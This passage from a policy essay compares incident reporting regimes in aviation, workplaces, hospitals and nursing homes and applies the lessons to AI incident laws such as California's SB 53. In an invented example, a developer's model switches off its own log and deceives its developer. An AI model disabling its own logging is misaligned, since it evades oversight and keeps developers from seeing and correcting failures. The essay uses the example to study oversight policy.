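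Who applies the test matters as much as the test itself. EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture Guidance Material* (2022) lists three matters on which countries differ: who draws the line, what role experts in the work should have, and how well the law protects safety data. New Zealand's aviation authority drew its line at recklessness, but aviation law there still made carelessness an offence. According to GAIN, the authority believed this made many people hesitate to report. Alaska Airlines promised its staff that they would generally face no discipline after an error investigation. However, it excluded any "series of errors" that showed a general lack of care, and defined a series as more than one error. Managers made that judgment, so a mechanic who had already made one mistake might not trust the promise.

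### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people aboard died. *Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) recounts that a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding. The crew told their company, but it had no system for warning other airlines.

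The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975 and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes the misgivings that followed, because the agency asking people to admit mistakes also punished violations. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to collect and analyse the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in 1976.

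Anyone can file a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers. The form asks what happened, and an identification strip at the top carries the reporter's name and telephone number. Two specialists screen each report within three days, according to Hooey. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to accident investigators and the FAA, with the names still attached in both cases.

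For everything else, NASA keeps the strip only briefly. An analyst can use it to call the reporter if the account is unclear. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy, so the reporter holds the only proof of who filed. Analysts also remove the names of other people and companies, and make dates and times less exact. If a hazard looks urgent, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it, such as the FAA. NASA had issued more than 6,800 alerts and similar notices by April 2021. De-identified reports also go into a public database, and a monthly newsletter retells some of them as lessons.

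The legal protection, set out in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), has two parts. The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. The other part applies when the FAA learns of a violation from another source. It may still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend his or her certificate if four conditions hold:

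1. The violation was inadvertent.
2. It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known of it.

This waiver is valuable only because the FAA still punishes people. A pilot who has strayed into restricted airspace has a selfish reason to file a report that week, because the stamped strip can protect them from suspension if a controller noticed. If the FAA stopped suspending certificates, that reason would disappear. ASRS is therefore good evidence that people will report their own violations to an agency that cannot punish them, but poor evidence that protection would work if there were no penalties to be protected from.

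NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*. The FAA says that NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

### Denmark changes its law

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the country's aviation authority to reveal the contents of confidential incident reports. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a five-year review by one of the authority's directors.

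Two years later the chairman of the air traffic controllers' association went on prime-time television to describe the obstacles to reporting, and a parliamentary committee asked to hear more. Parliament then passed a law, in force from August 2001, that made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024), a controller who reports within 72 hours is immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report and revealing a report are both punishable by a fine. At Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, supervisors put reports in a locked compartment that only the safety investigators can open. Naviair may still retrain a controller or take one off duty, but not as a punishment.

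According to GAIN, Naviair's controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the first year under it. GAIN also says that all 15 of the earlier reports concerned losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, compared with 40 to 50 of the later ones. Reports of these events therefore roughly tripled, and most of the rest of the increase came from events that controllers had not been reporting at all. Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

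The higher count is strong evidence that Danish controllers had been keeping quiet, since they are unlikely to have become three times as careless in a year. We cannot tell from it which part of the reform led them to report more, because Parliament introduced the duty to report, the confidentiality and the immunity together, while Naviair briefed its controllers extensively and set up a new investigation department. The fall after 1997 is more informative here, because the main change then was that outsiders could read the reports. It suggests that confidentiality matters a great deal even where the law on punishment stays the same.

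Working out how many events still went unreported also requires an independent count of the events themselves. Wei and Heim cite one such estimate, that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reached the FAA's systems. Denmark published nothing comparable for its controllers.

The Danish law also fits the economic account better than its admirers sometimes acknowledge. It left people with almost nothing to lose by reporting and more to lose by staying silent.

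### What nine industries suggest for AI

Wei and Heim's review covers nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven choices: its goal, who files and who receives reports, what type of incident it covers, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, who knows the reporter's identity, and what happens afterwards. The goal limits the other six choices. A system can aim to learn from failures or to hold somebody responsible for them. Wei and Heim found that few systems try to do both, because these goals usually require opposite choices.

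| Choice | Typical system for learning | Typical system for accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | An agency that cannot punish | A regulator |
| Events covered | Near misses and hazards as well as harm | Mostly serious harm |
| Duty to report | Voluntary | Compulsory, often with penalties |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential or removed | Known to the regulator |
| What follows | Warnings and shared lessons | Audits, fines or ordered corrections |

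Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need more than one system for reporting AI incidents. Companies would have to report severe harm promptly and could add the details later. Employees, users and outside researchers would have voluntary channels for near misses. Wei and Heim do not recommend one design, but they cite Shrishak in 2023 and Croxton and colleagues in 2024 among those who would model AI reporting on the FAA's voluntary programmes. They also cite bills introduced in Congress in 2024 to establish or explore a voluntary system within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body that does not regulate AI companies.

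At the invented San Francisco developer, the engineer who found that the model had switched off its own log could use such a channel to report it voluntarily, without waiting for lawyers to decide whether SB 53 required a report. A neutral agency could then warn other developers to check their logs. SB 53 separates the office that receives reports from the official who can seek fines, but it has no rule like the FAA's against using the reports in enforcement.

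### Doubts about copying aviation

A protected channel can attract many reports without making anyone safer. In the first half of 2025, the monthly number of voluntary reports to an American charter-aviation programme fell from 210 to 146. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) could not establish whether the cause was safer flying, the season or lower participation. Supporters reply that counting was never the purpose. Hooey quotes Charlie Billings, one of the founders of ASRS, who held that its value lay in careful study of the narratives. This is a fair answer, but it leaves open whether studying the narratives reduces accidents, and it makes the system hard to evaluate. An agency that wanted its budget renewed would also be tempted to cite the count anyway.

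Immunity is also harder to justify when the reporter is a company. NASA told the federal budget office that ASRS reports come from individuals, not business entities, and the FAA's waiver protects a person who made an inadvertent mistake. Under the AI laws, the company files the report. Reason excused the technician with the broken work stand because the airline was responsible for the equipment. If the airline could also escape blame by filing a report, nobody would be held responsible for the missed crack. An AI developer that rushed a release and then reported the resulting incident would be in the airline's position, so the argument for protecting its engineers does not support protecting the developer. The better precedent for companies is the EPA's Audit Policy, which reduced fines only for those that corrected the violation.

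Wei and Heim have other reasons to doubt that the aviation model suits AI. Airlines fly similar aircraft through shared airspace, so each gains from hearing about another's near miss. The few leading AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to disclose details of their models and training data, which investigators may need. Removing names would also protect them less than it protects airlines, because with so few developers, a detailed account of an unusual failure could identify the company to anyone who works in the field. A neutral agency could publish only the general pattern, but this would leave out some of the detail that makes the accounts useful.

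Labour unions help run some of the FAA's programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions. Wei and Heim also worry that the close cooperation behind the FAA's programmes could turn into regulatory capture in AI, where the regulator comes to serve the industry.

The railways show that a neutral agency is not enough. The Federal Railroad Administration copied ASRS and hired NASA to run its version, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A pilot can report to NASA without the airline's agreement, but the railway scheme depends on companies agreeing to take part. An AI scheme that needed each developer's consent could fail in the same way.

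Keeping voluntary and compulsory reports separate addresses some of these doubts. The FAA's voluntary programme leaves every compulsory report in place, so an airline cannot use ASRS to avoid reporting an accident. *Safety Culture* (Paylor, 2007) describes several layers of reporting in Britain too, with compulsory reports to the aviation regulator at the top. Even for compulsory reports, according to GAIN, the regulator's policy is not to prosecute an inadvertent breach that it knows about only from a report, unless there was gross negligence. A government could likewise fine AI developers that conceal serious harm while refusing to use voluntary near-miss reports against the engineers who send them.

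### Whistleblower protection as a substitute

The FAA can offer a pilot immunity because it controls the pilot's licence. AI engineers hold no such licence, so the state has few penalties to waive. They have more to fear from their employer, which can dismiss them or sue them for disclosing secrets. AI laws have so far dealt with this mainly through whistleblower protection.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a breach of the statute or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee monthly on any investigation. The EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act.

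California's protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the limits to late amendments that restricted who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The engineer who noticed the disabled log might not be covered if their normal job was maintaining databases. California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of suspected lawbreaking, but there may be no lawbreaking to report when a model deceives its developer without meeting SB 53's threshold.

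Even a broader whistleblower law would serve a different purpose from ASRS, which Hooey says is not a whistleblowing system. A whistleblower usually accuses somebody else and hopes that the authorities will act. A just culture is meant to collect mostly people's accounts of their own mistakes, sent to someone who will not punish them. Whistleblower protection makes people more likely to reveal a concealed danger, as the economic account recommends, but it gives them little reason to volunteer a near miss. SB 53 would not protect an engineer who switched off a safety monitor by accident and then warned other developers how easily it could happen.

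## The case that organisations meet the form of a rule and miss its purpose

Many sociologists who study organisations doubt that a report of a failure will do some good once it is filed. Economists and aviation safety specialists expect that it will, though they disagree about how to get people to report. A company can file every report on time, set up a safety committee and publish a long framework while its engineers work exactly as they did before. The strongest versions of the argument explain how this can happen even when everyone is honest and means well, which makes it hard to fix with larger fines or more immunity.

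### Decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, tried to explain why the official structure of many organisations had so little to do with their daily work. They argued that organisations adopt departments, job titles and procedures largely because regulators, funders and the public regard them as proper. An organisation with these structures attracts support and can defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not the structures improve its work.

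But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and close checking would expose the mismatch, so managers avoid it. They leave the work to professionals, keep the goals vague and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan called this separation of structure from activity "decoupling". In one of their examples, a hospital makes sure that qualified doctors treat patients by accepted methods but tries to ignore information about how many it cures. An AI developer would be doing the same if it counted closed incident reports but never checked whether the failures came back.

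Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be weaker where outsiders can judge the product. Customers and governments can find fault with a car more easily than with a high school graduate. A customer can check whether code written by a frontier model runs, but not whether the model would help a novice make a pathogen. If Meyer and Rowan are right, developers' procedures should affect practice more on everyday reliability than on catastrophic risk, the subject of SB 53.

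### How a procedure becomes proof of compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American courts treat employers' anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures. Civil rights law prohibits discrimination at work but leaves unclear what an employer must do to prevent it. Employers responded by creating these policies and procedures, which their lawyers then presented as evidence of compliance. Edelman calls this process "legal endogeneity", meaning that the organisations a law regulates help to determine what the law means. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of such structures.

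In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, a case from 2000, an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. The employer's policy required her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged that requiring her to complain to him was a defect but still ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

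In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) used the same sample to test whether this deference was linked to who won. For each structure that a judge accepted without scrutiny, the employee's odds of winning anything were about two-thirds lower. That drop is almost as large as the one for structures that a judge had examined and found adequate. By the end of the 1990s, judges accepted structures without scrutiny in about a third of opinions.

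Krieger and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from written opinions whether judges had already decided for the employer and cited the policy only as a justification. But the link was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise favoured employees more, and it also held in a type of ruling where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. Deliberate rationalisation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole link.

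AI law leaves a lot of room for the same process. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics staff in industry, argues that AI policy is already subject to legal endogeneity. People inside companies are the first to decide what compliance means. Nobody outside those companies has yet settled what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means in SB 53. If every developer sends events it is unsure about to an internal committee, a court might come to treat having such a committee as evidence of care, even if the committee has never classified anything as reportable.

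### Audits and rituals

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, described in *The Audit Society* (1997) how demands for accountability multiply paperwork. Auditors can rarely watch the work itself, so they check the organisation's own system for controlling it, and the organisation produces more records for them to check. In the 1990s, for example, academic auditors in Britain examined each university's procedures for monitoring its teaching, which are much easier to document than good teaching. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on Power to criticise model-focused AI audits and documentation as rituals that people carry out without considering how they would make a system safer.

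John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite studied nursing homes and described a related problem they called "regulatory ritualism", in which people follow the approved methods for reaching a goal but lose sight of the goal. If residents are getting poor care, a ritualistic manager writes a new rule or improves the charts. They did not think more detailed regulation would solve this. American inspectors had hundreds of specific rules to check, while Australian inspectors used 31 broad outcomes and gave more consistent ratings. Adding fields to an AI incident form could likewise lengthen reports without improving them.

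### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger explains how reporting can fail even when people record and review a hazard. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) summarise her study in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* and apply it to AI companies. Engineers had documented erosion of the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for this process, in which people gradually come to treat a warning as normal.

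The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA normally required evidence that a launch was safe, but this time the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard.

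The managers believed the launch was safe, so a fine for concealment would have had little effect on them. Better protection for people who report would not have been enough either, because the engineers had already reported the erosion. Something similar could happen at the invented San Francisco developer. If its model switched off minor logs ten times without causing harm, staff might start recording this as known behaviour and not consider that the eleventh case could be a critical safety incident.

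Barkett and colleagues argue that new rules alone are unlikely to stop this drift, since it happens while people follow the rules. They identify four causes, all of which they see in AI development: pressure to produce, false reassurance from past success, divisions within the organisation that keep information from the people who need it, and regulators who become too close to the industry.

### How a company can respond to a reporting rule

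In 1991 the management scholar Christine Oliver proposed that organisations respond to outside pressure in five ways. Winecoff and Watkins (2022) describe these in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* as ranging from passive compliance to active resistance. The table applies the five responses to AI reporting rules, using invented examples.

| Response | Meaning | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
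| Acquiescence | Conforming | Reporting every qualifying event promptly and in full |
| Compromise | Conforming in part, or balancing conflicting demands | Reporting the event but negotiating over how much detail to give |
| Avoidance | Disguising a failure to conform, or escaping the rule | Recording a deception by the model as a software bug |
| Defiance | Openly rejecting the rule | Refusing to report and challenging the law in court |
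| Manipulation | Trying to influence or control the rule itself | Lobbying for a narrower definition of an incident |

Most coping behaviour is avoidance. Besides reclassifying an event, a company might estimate the damage from a cyberattack at $950 million, just under the $1 billion threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk. It might delay a report by arguing that it has not yet "discovered" an incident. It could also move an activity out of scope, for example by launching a product outside the EU or passing the risky step to a customer. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, predicts that AI companies will shift activity across organisational and national boundaries in this way, but the paper is a policy argument without data.

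Flooding an agency with trivial reports is hard to place in the typology. It looks like acquiescence, but if the agency has few staff to read the reports, it can hide a serious event as effectively as not reporting it. Organisations can also do this without intending it as a tactic. A cautious lawyer who worries about penalties for missed reports, and sees none for unnecessary ones, may recommend filing everything.

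Outsiders would have trouble detecting some of these responses. In Gujarat, a cluster of pollution readings just below the legal limit revealed that auditors were misreporting. Frontier developers may file only a handful of reports each year, too few to form a visible cluster.

Oliver expected organisations to resist more where legal coercion is weak and where they face conflicting demands. Both conditions apply to large developers in California, since SB 53's fines are small beside their revenue, and investors want quick releases while the state wants candid reports. But some attempts to influence regulation could make systems safer. Some interviewees in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization* (2024) said that companies did more than the law required in order to persuade regulators that stricter rules were unnecessary, which is close to what Oliver called manipulation.

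### What happens inside AI companies

Most research on how AI companies handle such duties concerns "responsible AI", the industry's term for work on issues such as fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies. The participants were mostly Western, and only nine studies included people from Asia. The review gives the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft Research.

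More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible-AI work less priority than other AI development. In finance, healthcare and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws already applied, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it. This resembles what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The review also cites a 2023 study by Balayn and others, who found that many practitioners ran all the fairness metrics in a software toolkit without understanding them, then justified the model with the ones they picked.

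Documentation has become more common. Before about 2022 many teams kept no records of this kind, but more recent studies describe standard procedures, specialist staff and, in some companies, performance targets for good documentation. Yet practitioners told researchers they feared the process was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise, and several studies found that documentation had become little more than a compliance task. Deng and colleagues conclude that symbolic compliance, in which companies adopt formal procedures without materially changing their practices or risks, "may already be emerging".

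Their evidence also supports a simpler explanation. Practitioners often blamed shallow evaluations on a lack of time, money and staff. A team with two days to test a model before release will probably write a superficial report even if everyone wants a good one. Extra resources would help that team much more than a company that only wanted to appear to test its models.

Interviews can show that staff think a document is useless, but they cannot establish how often a document changed a decision. Only three of the 161 studies used contextual inquiry, which involves observing people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Deng and colleagues also say that researchers need to study frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose speed and high stakes may make them behave differently from established technology companies. The best evidence of box-ticking in AI therefore comes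 mainly from companies that the new incident laws do not cover.

A gap between appearance and practice does not always mean that the practice is bad. Winecoff and Watkins interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 young AI companies. Many of them disliked the vagueness of the term "AI" but used it to impress investors and clients, while trying to keep their scientific work rigorous.

### Can the argument be proved wrong?

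Sceptics can make this argument impossible to refute by counting whatever a developer does as evidence for it. They can say that a developer is hiding incidents if it files few reports and flooding the regulator if it files many. They can also say that a new safety team is only for show, and that the lack of one is contempt for the rule.

Testing whether organisations miss a rule's purpose requires specifying a result that would show the compliance structure was working, and measuring that result separately from the structure. Krieger and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly that did this for workplace discrimination. Agreements that held employers accountable for goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities increased the number who became managers. Diversity training, evaluations and networking programmes did little. Because some structures worked,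 the claim that compliance is always symbolic is wrong. The EPA studies of self-policing also contradict it.

Normalisation of deviance is harder to test, because researchers usually look for it after a disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and say these cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Many organisations tolerate small anomalies for years without a disaster, and some of them are probably right to. To estimate the danger, researchers would need to study those organisations too.

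For AI, outsiders could retest a sample of models and compare the results with the developers' own assessments, much as engineers rechecked the chimneys in Gujarat. They could also compare release decisions before and after internal reports. The sceptical view would be hard to defend if developers regularly delayed releases or withdrew permissions from models because of these reports, especially when doing so was expensive.

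### When ceremonies acquire real force

Even a structure that a company adopts for show can change what its employees do. Meyer and Rowan thought that people who publicly commit to a structure often work behind the scenes to make things succeed. According to *Minimum Viable Ethics*, colleagues see AI ethics staff as radical, though outsiders may find their strategies lacklustre. A formal role gives these staff a reason to attend meetings and ask awkward questions. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners often cited current or expected regulation to win support for their work, so a law that executives regard as a formality may still help an engineer who wants more time for testing.

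SB 53 can also make a ceremonial promise binding, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, even if the developer published it mainly to look responsible. If the developer weakens the promise instead, it has to publish a justification, which its employees and critics can read.

Researchers propose several ways to make organisations more likely to meet a rule's purpose as well as its form. Barkett and colleagues want safety staff to have the authority to delay a release and not to answer to the managers under pressure to ship it. They also want companies to respond in writing to safety objections. Krieger and colleagues urge judges to examine whether a procedure works before they treat it as evidence. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators make companies justify trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found.

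These proposals are plausible, but there is better evidence for holding organisations to concrete goals, as in the study of women and minority managers, and for close outside surveillance, as in the EPA studies. Concrete goals are harder to set for catastrophic risk than for hiring. A regulator cannot wait for catastrophes to happen and count them, and a target for fewer incident reports would reward companies for hiding incidents. The regulator could instead set a deadline for fixing each reported fault and have someone outside the company test the repair.

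## Do companies report what the law requires?

American employers, hospitals and nursing homes leave out a large share of the injuries they are required to report. Each of the three accounts predicts some under-reporting, but for a different reason that calls for a different remedy. If companies hide failures because reporting costs too much, a regulator should make discovery more likely. If employees keep quiet because they fear punishment, the regulator should protect them. But if nobody noticed the event, or nobody who noticed it realised that the rule covered it, neither a larger fine nor immunity will help much. This last case is closest to what the sociologists describe, since an organisation can have a reporting system that its staff rarely use.

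### How to count reports that nobody filed

Researchers cannot tell from the number of reports how many are missing, even when that number rises as sharply as it did in Denmark. To measure under-reporting, they need a second record of the same events, usually one kept for another purpose, such as insurance claims or patients' charts. They match the two records by name, date and place, then count the events that were never reported to the regulator.

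The second record will have gaps too, and a method called capture–recapture estimates how many events both records missed. Suppose a regulator has 60 reports of a certain injury, hospitals treated 50 such injuries, and 30 appear in both sets of files. The regulator therefore knows about 30 of the hospitals' 50 cases, or 60%. If it also knows about 60% of the injuries that hospitals never saw, its 60 reports are 60% of the total, and there were 100 injuries. The two records contain 80 of them between them, so 20 appear in neither. In general, the estimated total is

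N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of events in each record and m is the number in both.

The formula assumes that an event's presence in one record does not affect its chance of appearing in the other, which is often false. A dramatic accident is likely to appear in both records, while a sore wrist is likely to appear in neither, so the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low.

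### Workplace injuries in Michigan

In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness is Missed*, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006) compared two sets of Michigan records from 1999 to 2001. The first came from an annual federal Bureau of Labor Statistics survey, in which a sample of employers report injuries from a log that federal law requires them to keep. The second was the state's workers' compensation files. The researchers matched individual workers across the two sets, counted only people who missed more than seven days of work, and scaled up the results to represent all employers covered by the survey. The table gives yearly averages.

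| | In the compensation files | Not in the compensation files |
|---|---|---|
| In the federal survey | 13,685 | 17,115 |
| Not in the federal survey | 48,579 | 15,654 (estimated) |

The federal survey missed 48,579 (61%) of the 79,379 injuries and illnesses that appeared in at least one record. Including the estimated cases that both records missed raises the share missed by the survey to 68%.

That estimate depends heavily on how the formula is applied. Applying it to the totals in the table would put about 61,000 cases in the last cell, not 15,654. Rosenman and colleagues got the lower figure by applying it separately to each type of injury and each workplace, then adding up the results. The 61% doesn't depend on this choice, so it is the better number to remember.

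They also estimated that Michigan had 869,034 injuries and illnesses of every severity each year, three times the official figure of 281,567. That estimate assumes that employers leave out minor cases as often as long absences. But two earlier reviews of employers' records, cited in the paper, found that employers omitted injuries with lost workdays two to three times as often as injuries in general, so the true total was probably well below 869,034.

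A Michigan state department already held compensation records for most of the missing injuries, and many of those records came from the employers themselves. Rosenman and colleagues had heard anecdotally that in some larger companies one person fills in the federal survey while another handles compensation, which could explain why a company reports an injury to one office and not the other. Some of the compensation records were disputes, in which the employer may have denied that work caused the injury. The paper also lists financial and regulatory reasons for employers to under-report, but does not test how much they matter.

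### Why audits found so few errors

Federal audits suggested far better reporting. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, checks the injury logs of about 250 worksites a year. The employers checked had correctly recorded over 90% of cases for 2003 to 2005, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

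The audits covered different workplaces and later years than the Michigan study, but they also checked the log against weaker evidence. Inspectors compared it with medical files, accident reports and absence records that the employer supplied. Workers were the only outside source, and inspectors interviewed them in only about half of the audits. By then roughly two years had passed, so many workers had left or forgotten the injury. If a worker never told the employer about an injury, it would be missing from every file the inspector saw, and the audit would count the log as accurate.

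GAO also surveyed doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat injured workers. Two-thirds had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury. The same share knew of worksites that required a drug test after any reported incident, even if no one suspected drug use. These findings support the argument that fear of blame suppresses reports, at least at the first step, when a worker decides whether to tell a supervisor.

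Bonuses for injury-free periods can have the same effect without any threat, because a whole crew may lose its prize if one worker reports a sprained back. Half of the practitioners knew of such schemes at the worksites they served, and more than three-quarters believed that workers sometimes avoided reporting because of them. Among practitioners whom workers had pressed to play down an injury, 61% knew of a bonus scheme, compared with 41% of those who had felt no such pressure. This doesn't prove that bonuses cause the pressure, since dangerous workplaces may have more of both. However, 72% of practitioners also thought the schemes encouraged safe work. If recorded injuries fall after a company introduces a bonus, it could therefore be because work is safer, because workers are reporting fewer of their injuries, or both.

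Employers also had reasons not to report injuries, since a high injury rate can raise insurance premiums and lose a construction company its next contract. Economists describe this kind of calculation, and 53% of practitioners said that company officials had pressed them to play down an injury. But 41% also said that officials' misunderstanding of the recording rules affected the logs. Researchers told GAO that some record-keepers wrongly believed they had to log an injury only if it qualified for compensation, an error that training could correct.

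### What hospitals did not notice

Hospitals provide a better test of motive because investigators have compared what hospitals reported with patients' medical charts. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) randomly sampled 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people. Reviewers identified patients with warning signs, such as readmission within 30 days. Physicians then read those patients' charts and found 302 cases in which medical care had caused harm.

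HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined whether hospitals had recorded events that harmed patients in their internal incident systems. Hospitals answered investigators' questions about 293 events. Every hospital had an incident system, but staff had entered only 14% of the events, and only two of the 18 that caused death or permanent disability.

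The investigators asked administrators to explain each failure to report. For 62% of all events, the administrators thought staff had not considered the event reportable. Sometimes nobody had made an obvious error, or the harm was a known side effect, or it happened so often that it seemed ordinary. Staff reported only one of 17 events involving catheters, a common source of infection. This resembles the normalisation of deviance that Diane Vaughan found in the decisions leading to the Challenger launch. Another 25% of events went unreported even though staff usually reported events of that kind. Administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report the event.

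About half of US states required hospitals to report certain events to the state. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012) found that hospitals had reported only 3 of the 35 sampled events that state rules covered. Of the 32 unreported events, 6 contributed to a patient's death and only 1 appeared in the hospital's own incident system. HHS OIG concluded that hospitals were mostly failing to identify events, not withholding ones they knew about.

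Hospital staff treated the patients but did not think of what had happened as incidents. They knew something was wrong, because some patients had needed life-sustaining treatment. An economist could object that a hospital has good reason not to identify incidents. Administrators also had an interest in blaming confusion, and they were guessing at staff's motives two years after the event. But doctors and nurses had written enough in the charts for outside physicians to find the harm, and people who wanted to conceal a mistake would probably have left a thinner record.

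A second sample, from October 2018, suggests that hospitals have improved. The share of harm events they had definitely missed fell from 86% to 49%. The share they had definitely recorded rose less, from 14% to about 35%, because hospitals' answers left it unclear whether they had recorded the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, attributes much of the remaining gap to narrow definitions of harm. Hospitals were no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm, which is hard to explain if staff were weighing the consequences of each report.

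Even when hospitals noticed an event, they did not always report it to the government. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) examined the 94 events that hospitals had recorded internally. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and they reported five. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a death. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but reviewers found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

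HHS OIG thinks confusion over the criteria probably contributed to these omissions, and some hospitals could not tell whether they had reported an event. But the mistake about the bowel infection also kept an infection off that hospital's record. If confusion were the only cause, such mistakes should hurt hospitals about as often as they help them. Fifteen events are too few to test this, but a larger comparison could be enough.

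### Falls in nursing homes

Nursing homes have a more obvious motive to under-report, because the government publishes their rates of serious falls to help families choose a home. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) checked the homes' reports against hospital bills. Between July 2022 and June 2023, investigators identified 42,236 falls that put a Medicare-enrolled resident in hospital with a major injury. The homes had not reported 18,369 of them. For-profit homes left out 45%, non-profit homes 39% and government homes 33%.

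Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls in the study. A family that chose a home for its low rate may therefore have chosen one that kept poor records. This doesn't establish that the homes were cheating, because forgetting to report falls lowers the published rate just as hiding them does.

Homes left out 27% of falls among long-stay residents, who had been there more than 100 days, and 54% among short-stay residents. This difference counts against deliberate concealment as the main explanation. The government publishes a separate rate for each group, and the long-stay rate also contributes to a home's overall star rating, so a home that was managing its rating should hide long-stay falls first. Staff may know their long-stay residents better and be more likely to hear what happened to them in hospital. The investigators did not study the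 reasons, and the gap between for-profit and government homes means that some of the omissions could still be deliberate.

The share of falls that went unreported also varied between states, from 21% in South Dakota to 60% in Nevada and 61% in California. HHS OIG suggests that training or inspection practices in some states may produce more accurate records. If so, a regulator could improve reporting without changing the penalty.

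### Thresholds and unnecessary reports

If companies manage their reports to avoid a rule, events should cluster just below its reporting threshold, as pollution readings did in Gujarat. Employers can do this with OSHA's log, because they must record an injury that needs medical treatment but can usually leave out one that needs only first aid. More than a third of the practitioners in GAO's survey said a worker or company official had asked them for treatment that was inadequate for the injury but would keep it out of the log. One described a manager who took an injured worker from clinic to clinic until somebody certified that first aid was enough.

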